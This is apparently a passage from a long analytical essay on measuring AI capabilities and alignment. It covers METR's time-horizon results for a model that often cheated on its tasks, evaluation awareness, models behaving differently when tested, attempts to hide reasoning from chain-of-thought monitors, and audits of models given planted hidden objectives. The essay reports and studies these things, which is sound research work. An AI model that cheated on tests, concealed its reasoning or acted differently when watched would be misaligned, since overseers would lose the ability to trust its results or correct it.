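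In one experiment on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible gain it captured from 21 to 61 per cent, although some very easy pairs inflated the result. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, captured 69 per cent of the gain using ordinary scores on a sample of 500 questions, so GPT-5's poor result does not show a fixed limit on AI judges.

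Choosing by GPT-5's scores missed most of the possible improvement but was still better than choosing at random. By contrast, the proxies that Gao and colleagues optimized past their peak made the answers worse. Landesberg studied a single choice by an unchanging judge, not repeated training in which the answers move towards the judge's mistakes. He also notes that the reference labels are themselves proxies for true quality.

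He found this failure with the same labels that gave the respectable correlation of 0.47, so he did not need better ones. When he compared answers to the same question, those labels showed that the judge often chose the wrong answer.

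## METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Landesberg's judge scored answers that were at least attempts to answer the questions. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, could not assume that the model was attempting its tasks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, in June 2026. In some runs the model bypassed the task instead of solving it, and METR's result depended heavily on how it counted those runs.

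### The 50% time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR times people on the tasks, gives the tasks to the model and records how often it succeeds. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR then fits a logistic curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

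A simple curve of this kind gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

h / (h + t),

where h is the time horizon. A model with a horizon of 4 hours would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. METR's own curves can be steeper or flatter than this.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not the time for which a model can keep running. Any clock can measure an hour, but METR uses hours only to rank tasks by difficulty, and there is no physical quantity of ability behind them.

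*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The uncertainty has grown too. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the range was 5 to 66 hours. METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails at some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

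### Three results from the same attempts

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. An attempt counts as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

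| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

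An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose ten attempts at 12-hour tasks produce four honest successes, five cheating attempts and one ordinary failure. With the simple curve above, the horizon is 12 hours times the ratio of successes to failures. That is 12 × 4/6 = 8 hours if cheating counts as failure (the standard rule), 12 × 4/1 = 48 hours if METR leaves it out, and 12 × 9/1 = 108 hours if it counts as success. If one of the cheating attempts had been an ordinary failure instead, the result under the standard rule would still be 8 hours, but the other two would fall to 24 and 48 hours. When a model has few ordinary failures, there is very little data to set an upper limit on its horizon.

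### An error budget for the time horizon

An error budget for this measurement would look quite different from the one for a laboratory scale.

| Source of error | Size | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of tasks and attempts | 5 to 40 hours under the standard rule | More attempts and longer tasks |
| How to count cheating | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Deciding what to measure, or preventing cheating |
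| Cheating that METR missed | Unknown | Better detection |
| Difference between the tasks and real work | Unknown | Comparison with real work |

The interval under the standard rule covers a factor of 8, while the results under the three rules differ by a factor of at least 24. More attempts would narrow the interval but would not bring the three results closer together. We also cannot combine the spread between rules with the sampling error as a root of the sum of squares, because the three results are estimates of different quantities.

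Under the standard rule, the horizon describes what the model achieves by permitted means, given its tendency to cheat, so a model that cheated on a task gets no credit even if it could have solved it honestly. If cheating counts as success, the horizon describes what the model achieves by any means in a test environment with these particular bugs. Leaving out the cheating attempts treats the model as if it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Metrologists call this kind of problem definitional uncertainty. It arises when the definition of a quantity leaves out something that affects the result, and only a more precise definition can remove it.

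If METR wanted to measure what the model could do if cheating were impossible, the answer would lie between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270 hours, apart from sampling error. The lower limit applies if the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the upper limit if it would have solved them all. Even the lower limit assumes that METR caught all the cheating, because the standard rule counts undetected cheating as success.

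The definition would not matter if the model had never cheated, since all three rules would then give the same result. A model's behavior can therefore add uncertainty to its own measurement, which a kilogram weight's cannot. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory could get a different spread from the same model. The spread also seems to have grown since an earlier OpenAI model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated article credited to Smith, gives that model 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts as success, a factor of only 2.3.

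The last row of the table is also in dispute. Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons on real work. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should narrow the sampling error, and open-ended ones may be closer to real work, but neither change settles how to count an attempt that breaks the rules.

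### What METR could still conclude

METR didn't need an exact horizon to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the level OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI's own tests also support this conclusion. One uses 41 real bugs from the company's research that took its researchers hours or days to fix, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new models could still solve only some of the difficult bugs.

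This is a rough kind of bounded confidence. METR could say that the model was below a threshold without saying how far below. But the supporting evidence is not very independent. The benchmark scores came from the model's developer, and extrapolating a trend can't reveal a model that departs from it.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, whereas the West Virginia researchers could rent a diesel car without asking Volkswagen. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

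METR discovered that its main figure was unreliable by applying different rules to the same attempts and seeing that the results disagreed. It did this without a better measure of ability, so the strict form of premise (1) is false here as well.

### When fewer faults are more worrying

The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something more serious, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring the model's use inside the company, sharing the incidents, and not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such training might teach a model to leave its intentions out of the reasoning.

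METR then said that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of these faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. An example shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a new model a 60 per cent chance of being openly faulty, a 30 per cent chance of behaving well and a 10 per cent chance of hiding its faults. Suppose also that the tests always catch open faults and never catch hidden ones. If the tests find nothing wrong, the chance that the model behaves well rises to 75 per cent, and the chance that it hides its faults rises to 25 per cent. If hidden faults are much more dangerous than open ones, the evaluator has good reason to be more worried. Good behaviour is still three times as likely as hidden faults, and further clean results from the same tests will not change that ratio.

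Ordinary calibration doesn't separate the two explanations. An evaluator could test a cheating detector on models that cheat openly, but the detector's success rate there applies to a new model only if the new model's cheating is equally easy to see, and the evaluator doesn't know whether it is.

METR names evidence that could make a good result count in a model's favour. This answers the possible objection that if good and bad results both count against a model, no result could ever help it. METR says that checking whether models are merely getting better at avoiding the monitors requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests don't provide. A clean record supported by evidence from that access would be much more reassuring than a clean record alone.

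Bad results can also be ambiguous. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It warns that such a model may behave well without being truly aligned, or behave carelessly because it mistakes a situation for a toy environment.

### The argument from indistinguishable behaviour

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general problem as a theorem with three assumptions:

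- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible systems include some that can respond to signs of being tested.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

The two systems produce the same data with the same probabilities in those situations, so no test limited to those situations can distinguish them better than guessing would.

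In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Guardrails are always visible during the test but only half the time in actual use. One agent always steers away from the lava, while another takes a risky short cut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 trials each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time in the test and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

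The theorem on its own proves too much. Its proof needs only the finite test and the two matching systems, whether or not either responds to being tested. Two thermometers could likewise agree at every temperature a laboratory checks and disagree in between. People still trust calibrated thermometers because nothing in the physics of mercury would make one go wrong only at the unchecked temperatures. The theorem is a serious problem for alignment only if a system could realistically behave differently under test.

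Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was in use. After about 1,500 examples, it gave the correct label on every new prompt. This shows that people can easily build such a system on purpose, as Volkswagen's engineers did, but not that ordinary training produces one. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the signals, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and usually gave no valid label. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed something odd.

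Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action or set of actions, and I is the amount of information in the system's observations about whether it is being tested, measured with natural logarithms. If the clues let a system guess correctly 60 per cent of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore limit the error by making tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use, even if they can't read the system's intentions.

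But the limit must be very tight to be useful for rare behaviour. Transformer reports that in OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 task in 400. To rule out a difference as large as that rate, evaluators would need tests so realistic that the system could identify them only about 50.1 per cent of the time.

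Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception. The suggested remedy is to examine a system's internal computations, since two systems that act alike may compute their actions differently. But researchers would still have to show that they had interpreted those computations correctly.

### Published rates of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is already common enough that developers report it in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found that the model mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16 per cent of samples, according to Forkast. The figure for a version of GPT-5.5 was 43 per cent. As Transformer explains, the newer model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it.

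Other evidence gives little support to the more comforting explanation. METR observed substantial awareness of being tested, and OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's. These findings don't contradict Apollo's, because metagaming is a broader category and the tests were different. But they make it risky to treat the fall from 43 to 16 per cent as an improvement.

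Anthropic has also looked for awareness in the activity inside its models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card of April 2026, reports internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. For single turns in those conversations, the notes give these figures:

| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
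| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written mention only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8 per cent of turns, and reading only the model's words would have missed about 96 per cent of those. But the internal method failed to flag nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test, so neither method can serve as a gold standard for the other. The Hui–Walter method can't help either, because two methods applied to one population give only three independent counts for five unknowns.

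Anthropic's later system cards still describe the problem. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading in Claude Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behaviour. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, so how often it recognises tests doesn't measure the error in their results. Anthropic tried to measure the error directly by suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misbehaviour then became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with misuse. One explanation is that ordinary tests make the model look slightly too safe. Anthropic's alternative is that wondering whether a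 request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. The intervention was also incomplete, because it reduced written mentions of testing but had little effect on unspoken awareness.

Apollo was more cautious about the same model. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

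### Evidence from reasoning and ordinary use

Developers also have evidence beyond a single test. OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next response, and counts how often it misbehaves. It found very little metagaming in these simulations, presumably because the conversations resemble ordinary use.

OpenAI could also calibrate the method by simulating GPT-5.5, whose behaviour in real use it had already recorded. The estimated rates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, simulations of coding work inside the company predicted an increase in serious misbehaviour, and monitoring of the model's actual use there found an increase of similar size. If the model had behaved well in the simulation and badly at work, the two results would have differed, unless it also fooled the monitor.

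The simulated coding work is not perfectly realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the real record from a pair 58 per cent of the time when OpenAI asked it to, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A better judge might notice more clues, so this figure isn't an upper limit on what a model could detect.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning also catch substantially more than those that see only its actions. This advantage would disappear if models could shape their reasoning to hide things, so OpenAI measures how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. For reasoning of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. The ability is still slight, but OpenAI is investigating why it increased.

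Each of these sources could mislead, but a model would have to evade several different checks at once to appear safe in all of them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends combining measures in this way so that they constrain one another. It also cites a March 2026 report by NIST, the US measurement institute, which found that monitoring after release is still less developed than testing before it. OpenAI could compare its simulations with real use because it keeps the usage records, which outside evaluators such as METR depend on the company to share.

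## Human preference labels: what they measure

A program can often tell whether an AI system has fixed a bug, but not whether an answer is the one a person wanted, so developers ask people. Suppose someone writes to an AI assistant, "The heating in my flat is broken. What should I say to my landlord?" Answer A is a polite three-line message, ready to send. Answer B is a longer message that mentions the landlord's legal duties, followed by advice to keep a record of the problem. Five labellers, who are paid to compare answers, vote for the one they prefer, and A wins three to two.

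The developer records that answer A is better, but one labeller may have clicked on A without reading either answer, and others may have chosen it because they like short messages. Someone who voted for B may have thought both answers were fine and picked one because the form required it. The reward model learns only from the recorded choice.

### How often people agree

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a task like this to study how AI assistants should use what they remember about a user. Participants saw a query and two answers, and chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because they were incomplete or came from people who had failed attention checks or behaved oddly. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of them. Where they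 had called one answer slightly better, they preferred it again in only 17 of 29 cases, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about 23 per cent of the time.

Differences between people can't explain this, because each participant disagreed with herself. If she has a settled preference and reports it correctly four times in five, she will choose the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences who make independent mistakes at this rate will also agree 68 per cent of the time, so a developer who finds that level of agreement between two labellers can't conclude that they want different things. A reward model that predicted everyone's settled preference perfectly would match only 80 per cent of the recorded labels.

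Agreement between people depends heavily on the question. In *TaP* (2025), it was close to 80 per cent on 300 pairs of answers when labellers could also declare a tie. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. They had all passed two attention checks, so carelessness does not easily explain the low agreement.

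At the other extreme, *PairPref* (2026) asked annotators whether a user's stated preference applied in a new situation, and they agreed in 99.25 per cent of 400 cases. High agreement can be misleading if nearly every answer is the same. On another question in the study, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which reveals little about whether they would recognise the same exceptions. But agreement on the applicability question passed a test that corrects for one-sided answers.

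AI labellers agree with each other more often than people do. In *TaP*, they agreed over 90 per cent of the time. Agreement doesn't mean they're more accurate, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

### Carelessness, taste and questions with no settled answer

Some disagreement between labellers comes from differences in what they want, not from inattention. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines comparisons on which labellers disagreed and finds that they differed over how to organise an answer, matters of taste and whether the assistant should have refused. Yet the original release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement, which makes people's preferences look more uniform than they are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which most comparisons have only one labeller,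 so disagreement on those comparisons cannot appear.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the subject, traces disagreement to the material, the task design and the annotators themselves, and separates systematic from random variation. But even one careful person may find two labels equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Its two main causes are ambiguity and vagueness, which the workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* also distinguishes. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

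Most labelling tasks force people to choose one option. Imagine that 100 labellers split evenly between A and B. Here are three extreme explanations, with what would happen if the developer repeated the question or added a third option, "either":

| Explanation | Same choice when asked again | Choose "either" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Half firmly want A, half firmly want B | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks either answer is fine | 50% | 100% |
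| Everyone clicks at random | 50% | 33% |

The original vote is the same in all three cases, but a developer who did both checks could tell the cases apart. This would be harder with real labellers, because they are a mixture and some will remember their earlier choice.

Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that forced choices alone cannot show how many raters found several options reasonable, unless the task specifies how to answer in that case, for example with a clearly defined "maybe". Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, they found that choosing an AI judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could result in one that performed up to 31 per cent worse than the judge their method selected. When the task was to spot toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked second to last under forced choice but first when the ratings allowed more than one reasonable answer.

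However, they had that second kind of rating only from the models, so they tried a range of assumptions about how people would have answered. Their results therefore show how large the error can be, but not how large it usually is. Correcting the error seems to require fairly few extra ratings. In their simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the error in the rest.

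### Whether the preference existed before the question

The most natural view is that intent is a fact about a person, and labels reveal it imperfectly. If the tenant receives a threatening legal letter and replies, "That's not what I meant", she is probably right, although nobody has measured anything. She can also click the wrong button, notice, and correct it. Calling the click a mistake makes sense only if there was already a fact about what she intended. On this view, people should be more consistent when they care more, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did find clearer and more consistent preferences among answers that people had rated "much better". The researchers tested their models only on those answers.

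Statisticians can build this view into a model. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) asked four people which of two texts expressed more worry about immigration to the United States. The researchers used Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which assumes that every question has a correct answer and estimates how reliably each person finds it. Estimated reliability averaged 0.697 for the two research assistants and 0.740 for two of the paper's authors, so the researchers attributed part of the disagreement to the assistants' lower reliability. Like the Hui–Walter method for medical tests, this method replaces a gold standard with assumptions. One of these, that every question has a correct answer, is the point in dispute. If a question has no correct answer, someone who reads it differently from the others will still be estimated as less reliable.

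In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Neither response looks like a mistake, so there is no simple answer to which bet they preferred. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that labellers do this too, particularly when questions are ambiguous or value-laden. The paper adds that some labels reflect no preference at all, while others depend on the wording or order of the answers, effects that a model should not learn.

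Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Hardly any tenant would prefer a message about the plumbing, however the developer asked the question. The construction matters most when the options are close, which is also when labels are least consistent.

But metrologists rely on a quantity staying the same while they compare their instruments, and the construction of preferences undermines this. If asking a question helps to create the preference, two ways of asking may get different answers without either being inaccurate. Whoever asks can also influence the answer. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an AI system trying to satisfy a person's apparent preferences may do better by changing the person into someone easier to satisfy.

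### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Their main result concerns people whose preferences are perfectly definite. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in three parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The policy π is the resulting behaviour, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

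p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner p that ignores R and always produces π. Every R is then compatible with π, so even someone who could predict everything a person would ever do could not deduce what the person wants.

Different accounts of how a labeller chooses can predict the same choices but imply different preferences. Suppose a labeller chooses answer A over answer B 80 per cent of the time. Developers commonly assume that labellers are noisily rational, so that the odds of choosing A are e^d, where d is how much more she values A than B. Odds of 4 to 1 then give d = ln 4, or about 1.4. If she instead tends to choose what she likes less, d is −1.4, and if she chooses out of habit, d might be zero.

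This theorem on its own proves too much, because any thermometer reading is likewise compatible with any temperature, given a suitably faulty thermometer. Scientists usually dismiss such explanations as needlessly complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help us infer preferences. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, some absurd explanations are barely more complex than a description of the person's behaviour. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants to perform exactly the actions she performs.

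A realistic explanation of a person's behavior has to include the details of her biases. For instance, people will pay more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, based on informal arguments, that every realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. But they do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, an explanation is about as complex as its exact opposite, which reverses both what the person wants and how she pursues it.

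The mistake could have serious consequences. They note, citing earlier work, that whatever an AI system does, its shortfall under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst possible.

They repair the inference with what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These can't come from observation, but they may be modest. Assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed explanation. The Hui–Walter method requires a very similar assumption about diagnostic tests, so in this respect intent is no harder to measure than tuberculosis.

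Other cases need more controversial assumptions. If a labeller consistently prefers flattering answers, she may enjoy flattery, or the flattery may be distorting her judgement of quality. To choose between these explanations, someone has to decide which influences count as errors, and experiments can't settle that. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and in an experiment by Slovic and Amos Tversky, some people changed theirs after hearing an argument for the other side.

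Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She acts the same way in both cases, although the aims are opposite. If we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or watching Bob's behaviour, and we interpreted her thoughts correctly, we could tell which aim she had. Their theorem limits what people can infer from behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that Alice has no aim.

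### Whose preferences count

Even if everyone's preferences were definite and known, a developer would still have to decide whose to follow. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is a relation between a system and particular people, and that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". A system might do exactly what its developer wants, with full transparency, and still be misaligned with the people it affects. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance as well as engineering.

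Combining different people's labels doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three labellers rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No labeller has made a mistake, but no answer wins a majority against both of the others. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

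Larger samples don't help either. If 60 per cent of users like short messages and 40 per cent like long ones, asking more people makes the developer more certain that most users prefer short messages, but does nothing for those who prefer long ones.

LaCroix's argument gives us good reason to distrust a single score for how aligned a system is, but much less reason to think there is nothing to measure. Whether a passenger is moving depends on whether we compare him with the train or the platform, but the question has an answer once we choose. Similarly, a landlord may dislike a message that does just what the tenant asked for, so whether the message is aligned depends on whose wishes we compare it with.

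### Feelings as a physical quantity

Valence realism, a minority view, offers a physical referent for human preferences. It holds that valence, or how good or bad an experience feels, is a physical property of conscious states that people could in principle measure. Valence realists compare it with temperature and expect that people could improve crude instruments for valence as they improved thermometers. On this view, people ultimately pursue feeling better. A person's feelings respond directly to a new situation, whereas a reward model has to extrapolate from old labels.

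Valence would have to pass the same tests to do for intent what mass does for a scale. Instruments that work on different principles would have to give matching readings of it, and the match would mean little if researchers had tuned every instrument to fit what people say about their feelings. Valence would also need a unit for comparing one person's toothache with another's boredom. Proponents accept that the physical basis of valence and how to measure it are still open questions.

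Measuring valence successfully would still leave a larger gap, because valence differs from intent. A patient may ask for an honest diagnosis knowing that it could make her miserable. An AI system that measured her feelings perfectly but told her a comforting lie would not have done what she asked. Valence realists would need to show that systems should serve people's feelings even against their instructions, and no instrument can establish that. Measuring a physical quantity would not prevent gaming either, as the Volkswagen case shows. A system that developers rewarded for high valence readings might interfere with the sensors or drug the patient.

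### Defining a concept before measuring it

Social scientists have long measured things like democracy and ideology, which have no physical unit and whose meaning people dispute. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI evaluators adopt their approach. The approach starts from a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term. Evaluators then choose a specific definition, the systematized concept, and only after that build an instrument and measure with it.

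Wallach and colleagues use demeaning text as an example. People mean many things by "demeaning", so evaluators might define it as a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a social group to animals, objects or a disease. They could then train a classifier to find those patterns and record which ones appear in each output. Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers tend to skip the definition. Two well-known tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on online workers who had to interpret a broad description, perhaps in contradictory ways.

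An explicit definition lets people argue separately about whether it captures what matters and whether the classifier finds what it describes. People who know nothing about machine learning can join the first debate. For the second, Wallach and colleagues recommend several kinds of evidence, many of them familiar from work on construct validity in psychology. One is agreement with instruments that researchers have already validated, though relying on that agreement alone would restart the regress. Others, such as checking whether the measure covers every part of the definition or predicts what it should, don't depend on an earlier instrument.

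The approach leaves open who chooses the definition. Hate speech can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies the basic standing of a vulnerable group. One system might do better under the first definition and another under the second, and both measurements could be correct. A developer could also train a system to avoid every pattern on a published list, but the system might still demean people in ways the list omits. Wallach and colleagues say their proposal is "not a panacea" and will often expose the shortcomings of an evaluation. Exposing them is useful because readers can at least see which question the evaluators have answered.

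### Facts without a physical quantity

There can be a fact about whether a system did what someone intended even if no physical quantity corresponds to intent. Nobody can measure checkmate in physical units, but two chess players can establish beyond doubt whether a position is checkmate.

Evaluators can check compliance with some instructions without needing a theory of intent or a better standard than the instructions themselves. If a user says, "Do not delete this file", an evaluator can record the file's location and compute a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly change if the contents do. After the AI system has finished its work, the evaluator checks that the file is still there and that the checksum matches. Someone else can repeat the check with different software.

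Some cases are doubtful. The system might move the file to another folder, or leave it in place and delete the only program that can open it. The user may never have considered these possibilities, and her answer may depend on how the evaluator asks. But the clear cases are still clear, just as we can be unsure who counts as tall and still know that a basketball team is taller than a class of six-year-olds. *PairPref* found near-perfect agreement about when a stated preference applies, which suggests that many narrow questions have clear answers.

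A system can still keep the file and do something else the user would hate. A list of narrow conditions will always leave out some of what she cares about, and the theorems about incomplete proxies explain why strong optimization may sacrifice those things. The checks therefore support limited confidence about the listed conditions, and much less about her intentions as a whole.

A broader question usually covers some points on which labellers agree, some on which they disagree and some on which they have no settled view. If the developer repeated the comparison of the tenant's messages and allowed "either" as an answer, labellers might agree firmly that the message must mention the heating, disagree just as firmly about its length and have no settled view about its tone. The developer could then check whether each system's message mentions the heating. For length, the developer would have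 to decide whose taste to follow, ideally by asking the tenant. For tone, collecting more labels would produce a majority without revealing a preference.

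## Testing AI evaluations on planted flaws

A developer who has trained a model to invent citations knows what is wrong with it, whereas labellers may have no settled view about the tone of a message. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. Other people can examine the model without being told the fault, and the developer can count how often they find it. This test is the closest thing alignment research has to calibration. The planted fault serves the same purpose as the test pulses that physicists sent into their gravitational-wave detectors.

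### Auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit the errors of reward models, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the techniques included inspecting features active inside the model, which requires access to more than its answers. In another 2025 exercise, answers alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

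Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The same teams can't repeat the test to narrow the range, because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, training four versions for each behaviour and 56 models in all. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. All then had weaker or stronger training to stop them from disclosing the behaviour. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right.

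With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Success depended heavily on the behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with an extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 |
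| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Is sceptical of proposals to regulate AI | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback | Rarely | 15 of 16 |

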